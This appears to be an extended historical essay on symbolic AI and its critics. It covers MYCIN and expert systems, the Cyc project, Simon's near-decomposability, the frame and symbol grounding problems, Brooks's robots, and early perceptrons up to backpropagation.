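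Experts often could not say how they reached a judgement. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, the hardest part of the work came at the beginning, when the expert had to organise the subject for someone who knew far less about it, and the words experts use with beginners were probably inadequate for a program that had to perform well. One good expert might not be enough. When Xerox built a system to help design the paper paths inside copiers, the developers found that the knowledge was spread across many engineers. Some produced plausible designs but could not work out whether the designs would meet the requirements.

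The rules also affected one another. MYCIN's developers had to abandon their assumption that an expert could write a new rule without looking at the old ones. Suppose two rules each support *Streptococcus* with a factor of 0.1. Together they give 0.19, just under the threshold of 0.2, so MYCIN leaves *Streptococcus* off its list of likely causes. A third rule with a factor of 0.1 brings the total to 0.271, which puts *Streptococcus* on the list. The third rule may be correct, but the expert who writes it can't predict its effect without knowing about the other two and the formula that combines them. Five hundred rules form 124,750 pairs, and although most never interact, somebody has to find the ones that do.

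The Stanford group wrote tools to help, including TEIRESIAS, a program that let a specialist correct the rules while working through a case. The group considered TEIRESIAS a successful experiment, but MYCIN's specialists never routinely used the whole program.

### The market collapses

None of this discouraged investors at first. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. IBM, General Motors and others built systems for their own use. New companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold "shells", expert systems with an inference engine but no rules. Others, such as Symbolics, sold computers designed to run LISP.

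The boom was over by the end of the decade. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the specialized hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. That explanation fits the end of the LISP machines better than the end of the expert systems, which could run on other computers. Digital had already rewritten the language underlying XCON to make it run faster, and IntelliCorp converted its shell for PCs.

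Senator gives reasons that would have applied whatever the hardware. The systems were brittle, could not learn, and cost a great deal to build and maintain. Shells sold badly because most of the expense was in the rules, which the customer still had to provide. Some systems also handled a task that took up little of their users' time. Diagnosis, for example, is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would save little time.

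Research suffered along with business. Funding fell, and researchers avoided the term "AI" in their proposals. Nine papers at the 1982 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles, but by the early 1990s expert systems had disappeared from the conference's paper titles. Some researchers turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past cases instead of applying rules. Others turned to machine learning, partly because they hoped programs could acquire knowledge without interviews. Neural networks were also out of fashion, but they later benefited from cheap computers, which had ruined the LISP machine companies.

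Rule-based programming survived the collapse as an ordinary technique, which companies such as Oracle built into their database systems. The collapse therefore shows that expert systems were poor value for many buyers, but it doesn't show that symbols can't support intelligence.

### Writing down common sense

Lenat thought expert systems had failed because they lacked general knowledge, and that the only way to give a machine this knowledge was to write it down. He and Mary Shepherd started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat (1995) recalled that they began "knowing we had little chance of success", but saw no alternative.

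Lenat and colleagues planned to start by encoding about 400 articles of very different types from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. One of their test passages was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. For Cyc to draw the same conclusion, the team had to encode that people react only to events they are aware of, that news about famous people spreads, and that rivals take an interest in each other. The team then asked why anyone would pass the news along, and ended up writing an outline of human motives.

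This knowledge was supposed to cure brittleness. In the interview example, Cyc would look up its facts about asking questions. Asking is a kind of communication, and communication requires that the listener understand and that the speaker want to tell the truth. Answering also requires remembering correctly. By negating these requirements, Cyc could list exceptions that no medical expert had mentioned: the patient might have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly.

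Cyc was also supposed to make knowledge faster to add. Once it contained an entry for pewter, someone could copy that entry and change a few details to describe another alloy. Ten to fifty people would add the remaining 30,000 or so articles this way. At one paragraph a day, this would take about 150 person-years, and the whole project would take about a decade. Lenat expected that from the mid-1990s Cyc would know enough to learn more by reading.

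A knowledge base as large as Cyc's was bound to contain contradictions. Vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire. In ordinary logic, a single contradiction is enough for a resolution prover to derive the empty clause from its axioms alone, and so "prove" any conclusion. Cyc's developers therefore divided its knowledge into contexts, which they called microtheories. Dracula is a vampire in the context of the novel, and there are no vampires in the context of the real world. Each context has to be consistent, but different contexts may contradict each other. This limits the damage well enough, although the relevant contexts must still be chosen for each question.

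### What became of Cyc

Cyc grew to 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum. A critical history on neonvagabond.xyz gives a total of about 30 million assertions, which cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years. The labour was more than thirteen times the 1985 forecast, though that forecast covered only the encyclopedia. Cyc did not start educating itself in the 1990s, and people were still adding to it by hand in 2021.

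Cyc did find some uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for instance, used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database queries, much as LUNAR had done for geologists. Cycorp, the company that took over the project from MCC in the 1990s, sold it to businesses as an alternative to machine learning. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) argues that machine learning finds correlations instead of causes, needs a lot of data and can't explain its results. This is a sales pitch, but a system that reasons from written statements can list the ones it used.

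Lenat made a broader case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in 2023, shortly before Lenat died that August. It lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its reasoning, weighing arguments for and against a conclusion, and keeping track of contexts. Lenat and Marcus thought language models fell short on many of these and proposed combining the models with a system like Cyc. The language model would supply fluency and breadth and could suggest new statements for the knowledge base, and the symbolic system would check the reasoning. This role for Cyc is more modest and more plausible than the one Lenat had planned in 1984.

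Cycorp carried on without him, but outsiders cannot easily judge what it has. The company withdrew OpenCyc, the free version of part of the knowledge base, in 2017, and Cyc has played little part in the public tests researchers use to compare AI systems. IEEE Spectrum judged in 2021 that Cyc was "nowhere near" general intelligence. Its supporters can reply that it still needs more knowledge. Lenat and colleagues anticipated this reply from the start, writing that if Cyc failed to improve other programs, the reason might be that it had not yet approached its final size. But supporters could give the same reply after any failure, and after four decades the burden of proof is on those who think another million statements would make the difference.

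In their 1985 plan, the Cyc team assumed that people would have to encode the world's knowledge by hand. They argued that a digital encyclopedia would be of little use because programs could extract practically nothing from raw text. That was true of programs in 1985, but language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from raw text, so people don't have to write it all down.

Cyc's record is therefore stronger evidence against designing symbols by hand than against the Simon hypothesis. The project may have fallen short because Lenat's team wrote too few statements, or because common sense does not consist of statements at all, as Dreyfus had been arguing since before Cyc began.

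## Does the world divide into discrete parts? The arguments from 1962 to 1993

Writing down common sense one statement at a time works only if one can also understand the world one part at a time. More than twenty years before Cyc, Simon (1962) gave a general reason to expect this. He argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems tend to consist of parts with strong interactions within them and only weak interactions between them, a property he called near-decomposability.

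### Two rooms and four cubicles

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room are poor ones. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will have almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ widely. A few days later, the temperature will be nearly uniform throughout the building.

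A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. The cubicles in room A start at 10 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 30 and 40. Inside a room, a cubicle's temperature changes by 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference from its neighbour. Each cubicle also shares a wall with the matching cubicle in the other room, where the rate is only 0.01. The first cubicle in room A therefore follows this equation, and the other three follow equations of the same form:

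da₁/dt = 1 × (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01 × (b₁ − a₁)

The difference between the two cubicles of a room is 10 degrees at the start. It fades at rate 2, not 1, because one cubicle cools while the other warms. The average temperatures of the rooms, 15 and 35, differ by 20 degrees, and this difference fades at rate 0.02:

difference inside each room = 10 × e^(−2t)

difference between the rooms = 20 × e^(−0.02t)

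The first difference halves every 21 minutes and the second every 35 hours.

| | Room A, first cubicle | Room A, second cubicle | Room B, first cubicle | Room B, second cubicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After 2 hours | 15.3 | 15.5 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| After 100 hours | 23.6 | 23.6 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

For the first two hours, one can predict what happens in room A quite well without knowing anything about room B. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, because the rooms affect each other only through their averages. The rooms illustrate Simon's two general propositions about nearly decomposable systems. In the short run the parts behave almost independently, and in the long run each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

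If the wall between the rooms lets through more heat, so that 0.01 becomes 0.5, the difference between the rooms fades at rate 1 and the separation is lost. After half an hour, room A's average has already risen from 15 to 18.9 degrees, while its cubicles still differ by 3.7 degrees. Someone who studied only room A would have expected its average to stay at 15.

### Why the world might be like this

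Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature and explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Tempus builds a watch of 1,000 parts in one go, and it falls to pieces whenever the phone rings and he has to put it down. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so an interruption undoes only the unit he is assembling. With one chance in a hundred of an interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation gives about 2,000.) Complex things that can form from stable smaller things will likewise appear much sooner than things that cannot, so most of the complex things we find should have parts.

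The same property makes problems easier to solve. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A blind search would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks at its correct setting, one can solve the dials separately, in about 500 attempts altogether. Means-ends analysis in algebra depends on something similar, since removing an unwanted 2X from one side of an equation doesn't undo the other steps.

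Simon generalised this into what he called the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. If this is true, a tolerable description of reality can leave out nearly all possible interactions, and someone writing facts into a program can also leave out a great deal.

Simon noted exceptions. For example, most industries in an economy deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them. A later commentary with the same title as Simon's paper, *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems are full of connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that Simon only hoped these would matter less. Simon also saw that the evidence might be biased, because people may fail to notice or understand any important complex systems that lack separable parts. He did not try to settle how far the world really has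 parts and how far people see only the parts they can understand.

The watchmaker argument applies best to molecules, organisms and organisations, which form from smaller stable units. It gives less reason to expect separable parts in a photograph or a conversation, and it offers no method for finding the parts.

### 256 pixels

In the heat example, Simon knew where the walls were before he calculated anything, but data from a camera or scanner don't come already divided into parts. A black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 pixels, so there are 2^256 possible images, or about 10^77, which is too many for anyone to list the ones that show a 7.

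Nobody can write useful rules about single pixels either. In MYCIN, a doctor could learn something just from knowing that an organism was rod-shaped, but we learn almost nothing from knowing that the pixel in row 4, column 9 is black, because that pixel could belong to any digit or to a smudge. Suppose the image shows a 1 as a vertical line twelve pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving the line one column to the right changes 24 pixels, and the digit is still a 1. Adding a bar to the left of its top changes only five pixels and turns it into a 7.

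The 7 has two parts, a bar and an upright stroke, and a program could describe it as a symbol structure made of them. But the stroke covers different pixels in every image, so no one can mark its boundaries on the grid in advance. Mong and Suen therefore needed a long procedure to find the strokes before they could apply their rules about digits. Pixels make bad symbols, but a machine could still learn better ones from images.

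Simon did not think that people store pictures as grids of dots either. *The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) discusses experiments in which Adriaan de Groot showed people a chess position for about five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters replaced the 20 to 24 pieces almost without error when the position came from a real game, but did only slightly better than weak players when the pieces were placed at random. Simon concluded that masters remember familiar relations among pieces, for example that Black has castled on the king's side with a bishop defending the knight.

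These experiments are reasonable evidence that people use symbol structures to remember what they see. They are also evidence that people learn which structures to use, since masters acquire their patterns by playing and studying chess. The programs in Simon's book were often given their structures. Laurent Siklóssy's program learned to describe pictures in a foreign language, but it received each picture as a list of objects and relations. Stephen Coles's 1967 program could recognise objects in simple pictures on a screen and use them to interpret an ambiguous sentence, for example to work out who had the telescope in "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope".

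### Categories without definitions

Knowing the parts of something doesn't always tell us what kind of thing it is. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Chess has winners and losers, but throwing a ball against a wall does not. Chess also lacks the luck involved in many card games. He found no feature that all games share and only games have. He compared games to a family in which some members have the same nose and others the same way of walking.

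In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people treat many everyday categories this way. She asked students to rate various animals as examples of birds, and they put robins near the top and penguins near the bottom. People also took longer to confirm that less typical members belonged to a category. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the most typical members shared the most features with the rest of the category.

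This is a problem for rules such as "if it has feathers, flies and sings, it is a bird". The rule excludes penguins, and each correction has exceptions of its own. But this is a problem with definitions, and Newell and Simon did not require a symbol to have one. A program could use the symbol BIRD whenever an animal was similar enough to stored examples, or whenever a trained network classified it as a bird. It could also attach a number for typicality, as MYCIN attached certainty factors to its conclusions.

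Typical examples do not combine in any simple way. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out in 1981 that a guppy is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Understanding "pet fish" therefore takes more than merging a typical pet with a typical fish. Rosch's results are strong evidence against definitions written by hand, but symbols that combine according to rules still have a use.

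### Dreyfus against independent facts

Hubert Dreyfus did not think better definitions would help. In 1965 he argued that programs for digital computers lacked three human abilities. People are vaguely aware of things outside the centre of their attention, which he called fringe consciousness. They can tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and they can tolerate ambiguity without working through every possible meaning. Programs instead used heuristic search, trial and error, and exhaustive enumeration. Dreyfus accepted that some intelligent activities did not need these abilities and could be programmed. He thought the others would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

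The telescope sentences illustrate Dreyfus's point about ambiguity. A parser with a hand-written grammar could find thousands of parse trees for a sentence that a listener understands at once, usually without noticing that it is ambiguous. Statistical parsers later chose among the trees quite well on ordinary digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware, though he was right that people were not going to write down everything such a choice depends on.

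In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, traced the difficulty to a philosophical tradition. They quoted the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein's first book, which he later rejected. It describes the world as the totality of facts, each logically independent of the others and built from simple objects. On the brothers' account, Newell and Simon turned this picture into an empirical claim and a research programme to find the primitive elements in the mind that mirror the primitive elements of the world.

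Taken literally, the charge is too strong, because programs can contain rules that connect facts, and expert systems consisted largely of such rules. Simon's 1962 argument also requires only that most connections be weak. Dreyfus and Dreyfus have a better case when they object to elements that mean the same in every context. "The door is open" may be an invitation to a guest, a warning to a guard or an explanation for a cold room. A programmer can add a symbol for each meaning, but then has to specify when each applies.

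This counts against symbols as such if a symbol must be a fixed token with the same role everywhere, like ELEPHANT in a LISP program, but not if it can be a cluster of patterns that vary with context, as in the Elman network that Touretzky cited.

### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a difficulty that looked much smaller. They wanted a program to reason in logic about the effects of actions. One of their examples, according to *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, was starting a telephone conversation by looking up a number and dialling it. To show that the plan would work, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number.

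*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler case. An object is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Given one formula for what painting does and another for what moving does, we can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

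The obvious remedy is to state everything that each action leaves alone. Here are three actions and four facts about a room:

| Action | Colour of the box | Position of the box | Lamp on or off | Door open or shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the box | changes | same | same | same |
| Move the box | same | same or new place: changes | same | same |
| Press the lamp switch | same | same | changes | same |

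Three entries describe changes, and each of the other nine needs a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Adding a window to the room would require three more of these statements. With 100 actions, 1,000 facts and five changes per action, there would be 99,500. These statements are called frame axioms, and the frame problem was originally the problem of how to avoid writing them.

People normally assume that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic cannot express this assumption, because adding a new fact never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which a new fact can do so, but in 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case that exposed a problem with them. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. The program should conclude that the person dies. But a rule that only minimizes exceptions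 to the assumption of no change also permits a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. Both stories contain one exception, so the rule gives no basis for choosing the right one.

Raymond Reiter's 1991 solution uses ordinary logic, with one statement per fact that lists every way the fact can change. For example, the box is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or it was already blue and the action was not painting it another colour. The room then needs four statements, and the larger example needs 1,000 instead of nearly 100,000. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that this solves the problem of writing the facts down but not that of reasoning with them. After each action, a program may still have to check each of the 1,000 facts to work out that it still holds. Thielscher's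 own method computes the new state from the old one by changing only what the action affects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the technical problem as more or less solved. That is a success for symbolic AI, and the original frame problem is no longer an argument against symbols. But these methods work only if somebody knows what can change what. If a programmer forgets that moving a box into a pot of paint changes the box's colour, Reiter's statement about colour is wrong. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* mentions the lack of a uniform way to decide what can affect what as a possible ultimate limitation.

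### Which facts matter?

Philosophers took up this remaining difficulty and also called it the "frame problem". Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. It should update the cup's position, and it can ignore the teapot's colour and the date. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a few dozen facts could check them all every time it moved its arm, but one with as many statements as Cyc could not.

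Many programs update only the facts that an action obviously changes, which is fast but misses the spoon. Which facts are relevant depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear. Rules for relevance would therefore first have to identify the task or context, and Dreyfus argued that this requires picking out relevant features in a still broader context. He called the result "a regress of contexts".

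The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that in principle anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. He considered this a fundamental barrier to explaining thinking that can draw on anything a person knows as computation. One reply is that people often miss consequences too, so a machine need not find everything relevant to be intelligent. That is true, but it does not explain how people usually find enough. Another reply is that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. This shows that large stores of facts can be searched quickly, but the robot must first realise that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up.

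Fodor also showed that the claim that most actions leave most things unchanged depends on the choice of symbols. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. Nobody would use such a concept, but logic alone doesn't exclude it. Simon's claim that most things are weakly connected has the same limitation, since it holds for descriptions in terms of temperature and position but not fridgeons.

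People therefore solve a large part of the problem when they choose a program's vocabulary. A machine that learned its own vocabulary would have to solve that part itself, whether or not it used symbols. Some philosophers argue that the relevance problem arises for neural networks as well. The problem is a strong objection to fixing the relevant facts in advance, but it counts against symbols as such only if there is a reason why a system that uses them could never learn what is relevant.

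### The grounding problem

Another question is how the words in a program's vocabulary come to be about anything. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how the meaning of symbols could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes.

Harnad started from the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer Chinese messages with other Chinese characters. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He answered the suggestion of adding cameras by saying they would supply "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol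 grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts.

Harnad added a case that does not depend on a man in a room, in which someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar words. Harnad and colleagues later studied real dictionaries in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), looking for a set of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions. A toy dictionary might define "giant" using "big", "big" using "small", and "small" using "big". Someone who learns "big" by seeing big things can work out the other two words. Learning only "giant" that way doesn't help with "big" and "small", because they are defined only by each other, so at least one of them has to be learned from outside the dictionary.

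Unlike Searle, Harnad thought the problem had a solution, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) emphasises. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution. The senses produce what Harnad called iconic representations, copies of the patterns that objects make on the eye or ear. The system reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish one category from another. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, from which the system can build other symbols. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise the first zebra they see.

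Harnad expected that neural networks would learn the categories and that symbols would combine them, so he objected only to symbols that have no contact with the world. The question remains relevant to language models, which learn mainly from text. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still describes text as ungrounded.

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson replied in 2007 that Newell and Simon's hypothesis already included grounding, because they defined designation as requiring a working connection between a symbol and its object. Vera and Simon had taken the same view in 1993, writing that perception and movement give a symbol system its semantics.

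Nilsson is right about the definition. The hypothesis was also about intelligent action, so Searle could accept that a robot can find doors and still deny that it understands what a door is. But building a connection to the world is much harder than requiring one, and most symbolic programs of the time left it to their users. MYCIN's only contact with bacteria was through a doctor who typed in laboratory results, and if its word for a bacterium had been wrong, MYCIN could not have detected the error.

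### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks of MIT thought symbolic AI had taken up problems in the wrong order. He wanted to begin with complete machines that could get around in a real building, and add harder abilities later. The title of *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) refers to animals that behave intelligently without solving any of the problems AI researchers usually chose. Brooks's robots did not keep a central model of their surroundings. He argued that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot can look at it again whenever necessary.

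One robot had three layers of control, all running at once. The lowest kept it from hitting things. Every second, sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects. If something was straight ahead, one small unit stopped the robot. Another treated each object as pushing the robot away, added up the pushes and turned the robot in the resulting direction. The second layer made the robot wander, and the third sent it to explore distant places. The higher layers could override parts of the lower ones, but the robot still avoided obstacles while it explored.

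This robot has no frame problem in the original sense. It doesn't need to infer that a chair is still where it was, because it measures the distance again a second later. Its signals are also connected directly to the world. Brooks had shown that some useful behaviour needs no stored description or plan, which is evidence against symbols in general, at least for moving about.

Vera and Simon disagreed. They called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", since the robots turned sensor readings into internal signals that led to motor commands. This description relies on the very broad meaning of "symbol" that Touretzky and Pomerleau objected to. Like the steering network ALVINN, the robots do not meet the stricter definition of 1976, and they are too far from general intelligence to refute the hypothesis. Brooks had hoped to reach the intelligence of an insect by 1990, but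 Vera and Simon had seen no report that he had succeeded.

Vera and Simon had a better reply to the claim that symbolic programs cannot react to a changing world. They described a program for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A conventional program works out a series of goals and keeps them in memory, so it fails if somebody moves a disk. Their program looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if it can. If it can't, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. It repeats this until it can make a move, and then looks at the puzzle again. The program needs no plan or stored model of the pegs, and it can continue from any arrangement of the disks.

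A symbolic program can thus depend on the current situation as much as one of Brooks's robots does. People also seem to use both methods. Vera and Simon report that beginners often solve the puzzle by looking at the disks, and tend to plan whole sequences of moves as they improve. However, the program looked for "the largest disk not on the target peg" because its programmers had told it to, and that feature is what makes the puzzle easy. It is much harder to say what a robot should look for in a kitchen.

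Dreyfus made a similar criticism of Brooks. He approved of doing without a central model, but thought that Brooks's robots avoided the frame problem instead of solving it, because they responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings. They could not learn that something they had always ignored had become important.

Vera and Simon explained why such a robot can work with the same idea as the example of the building with its rooms and cubicles. The environment has to consist of fairly independent parts and be empty enough that the things the robot ignores seldom require an immediate response. An office corridor meets these conditions reasonably well. Chuck Thorpe and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had built robots similar in function to Brooks's. These robots managed well indoors but failed badly outdoors. Brooks's robot had no central model of the corridor, but people had still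 decided that it should measure distance and ignore colour.

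## Neural networks as a rival theory of mind, 1958 to 1990

Brooks chose in advance what his robots would respond to. Thirty years earlier, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had tried to leave that choice partly to chance and partly to training.

Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) contrasted two theories of memory. In the first, the brain stores coded copies of what it has sensed and recognises a thing by comparing it with those copies. In the second, experience leaves only new pathways between cells, and a familiar sight sets off the right response through those pathways without any search. Rosenblatt took the second position, which he called "connectionist". If he was right, a brain could remember something without storing a symbol structure for it.

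### Rosenblatt's machine

The word "perceptron" now often means a single threshold unit, but Rosenblatt's perceptron was a whole machine. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the first large one, the Mark 1, which filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed, randomly wired connections. Only the connections from the association units to the response units could change. Electric motors turned the dials that stored their weights.

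In the 1958 paper, units that had been active simply gained strength. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a rule that corrects errors. For an input x, an output o and a correct answer t, each of them 0 or 1, it changes the weight w as follows:

w → w + η(t − o)x

If the output is right, nothing changes. If it is 0 and should be 1, the weights from all active inputs rise by η and the threshold falls by η. If it is 1 and should be 0, the opposite happens.

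Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means answering 1 if at least one input is 1. Both weights and the threshold start at 0, η is 1, and the unit goes through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11 repeatedly. It needs four corrections:

| Input | Output | Correct answer | New weights | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | −1 |
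| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

After that it answers every case correctly. Rosenblatt proved that if some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights.

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron project, presented it to the press in July 1958, before the Mark 1 was built. In one demonstration on an IBM computer, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right, and got 97 out of 100 correct. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

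Telling left from right was a much easier task. A perceptron treats two images as similar if they light up many of the same sensors. Squares on the left overlap with one another, and a square overlaps more with a triangle in the same place than with a square on the other side. According to Olazaran, the machine therefore could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size that appeared at random on either side.

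### What one layer cannot do

For some simple tasks, no suitable weights exist. The best-known is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other but not both". A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ would have to meet four conditions:

- Input 0, 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Input 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Input 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

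Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition.

A network with one hidden unit can compute exclusive-or. The hidden unit has weights of 1 from both inputs and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, plus the hidden unit's signal with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. It fires when one input is active, because its sum is 1, but not when both are, because the sum is then 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

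Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked how much of an image the association units in a machine like Rosenblatt's must be connected to, if each unit can be connected to only part of it. To decide whether the number of black points is odd or even, at least one unit has to be connected to every point in the image. For an image with two points, this task is exclusive-or.

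Minsky and Papert also considered whether a figure is all in one piece. A figure might have three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short vertical line at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar. If both lines go to the top bar, the bottom bar is separate. Moving one line to the bottom bar connects all three, and moving both leaves the top bar separate.

Suppose that no association unit receives input from both ends. Let E be the amount by which the response unit's total exceeds its threshold when both lines are at the top. The figure is then in two pieces, so E must be zero or less. Moving the left line adds some amount a to the total, and moving the right line adds b. Either move alone connects the figure, so E + a and E + b must both be positive. Since E is zero or less, b must be positive, which makes E + a + b positive too. The perceptron will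 therefore classify the figure as connected when both lines have moved, although it is in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two ends as inputs.

An ordinary computer program has no such difficulty. It can start from one black dot, mark all its black neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If any black dots remain unmarked, the figure is not in one piece. Minsky and Papert found that a serial computer needed very little memory for this.

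David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people also can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. That is a fair answer if the perceptron is a model of human vision, but a theory of the whole mind also has to explain how people can count the dots or trace a line with a finger.

### The controversy over *Perceptrons*

The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) concerned perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt's group and others already knew that hidden units could overcome some of the limits, but they had no good method for training them. On multilayer networks, Minsky and Papert offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as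 proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later complained that AI researchers had appropriated the work for this purpose, and said that more than half of the book contained findings in the perceptron's favour.

Minsky and Papert had not been neutral, though. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind their research, and both said they had wanted to stop money going to projects they considered misguided. Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school, and their quarrels at conferences drew spectators. Charles Rosen, who led neural network work at the Stanford Research Institute, thought Minsky resented Rosenblatt's fame in a field that Minsky had tried and abandoned.

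The book was only partly responsible for the decline of neural network research, which had begun before it appeared. Rosen's group left the field when its money ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had developed a similar learning rule with Marcian Hoff, had turned to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, but he had already failed to get money for a large project. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

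Olazaran argues that the proofs did not require anyone to abandon neural networks altogether, and that symbolic AI prevailed because it had more powerful support, including funding agencies and the digital computer. In a later article, Olazaran attributes the "official" reading of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. This explains well how a guess about multilayer networks came to be treated as a theorem. However, a funding agency in 1969 also had an ordinary reason to hesitate, since nobody could yet train the networks that were supposed to do better. Newell and Simon's remark in their 1975 lecture that their hypothesis had no specific competitor was partly a result of this history, because few people were being paid to develop one.

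Papert himself later mocked the standard history. In an essay reproduced in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, he retells it as a fairy tale about two sisters, both daughters of cybernetics, one of whom took after the brain.

### Training the hidden units

Hidden units are hard to train because the examples specify the network's correct output but not what each hidden unit should do. When the output is wrong, training requires working out how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation, which others had discovered earlier. It uses the chain rule of calculus to find the rates of change used in gradient descent.

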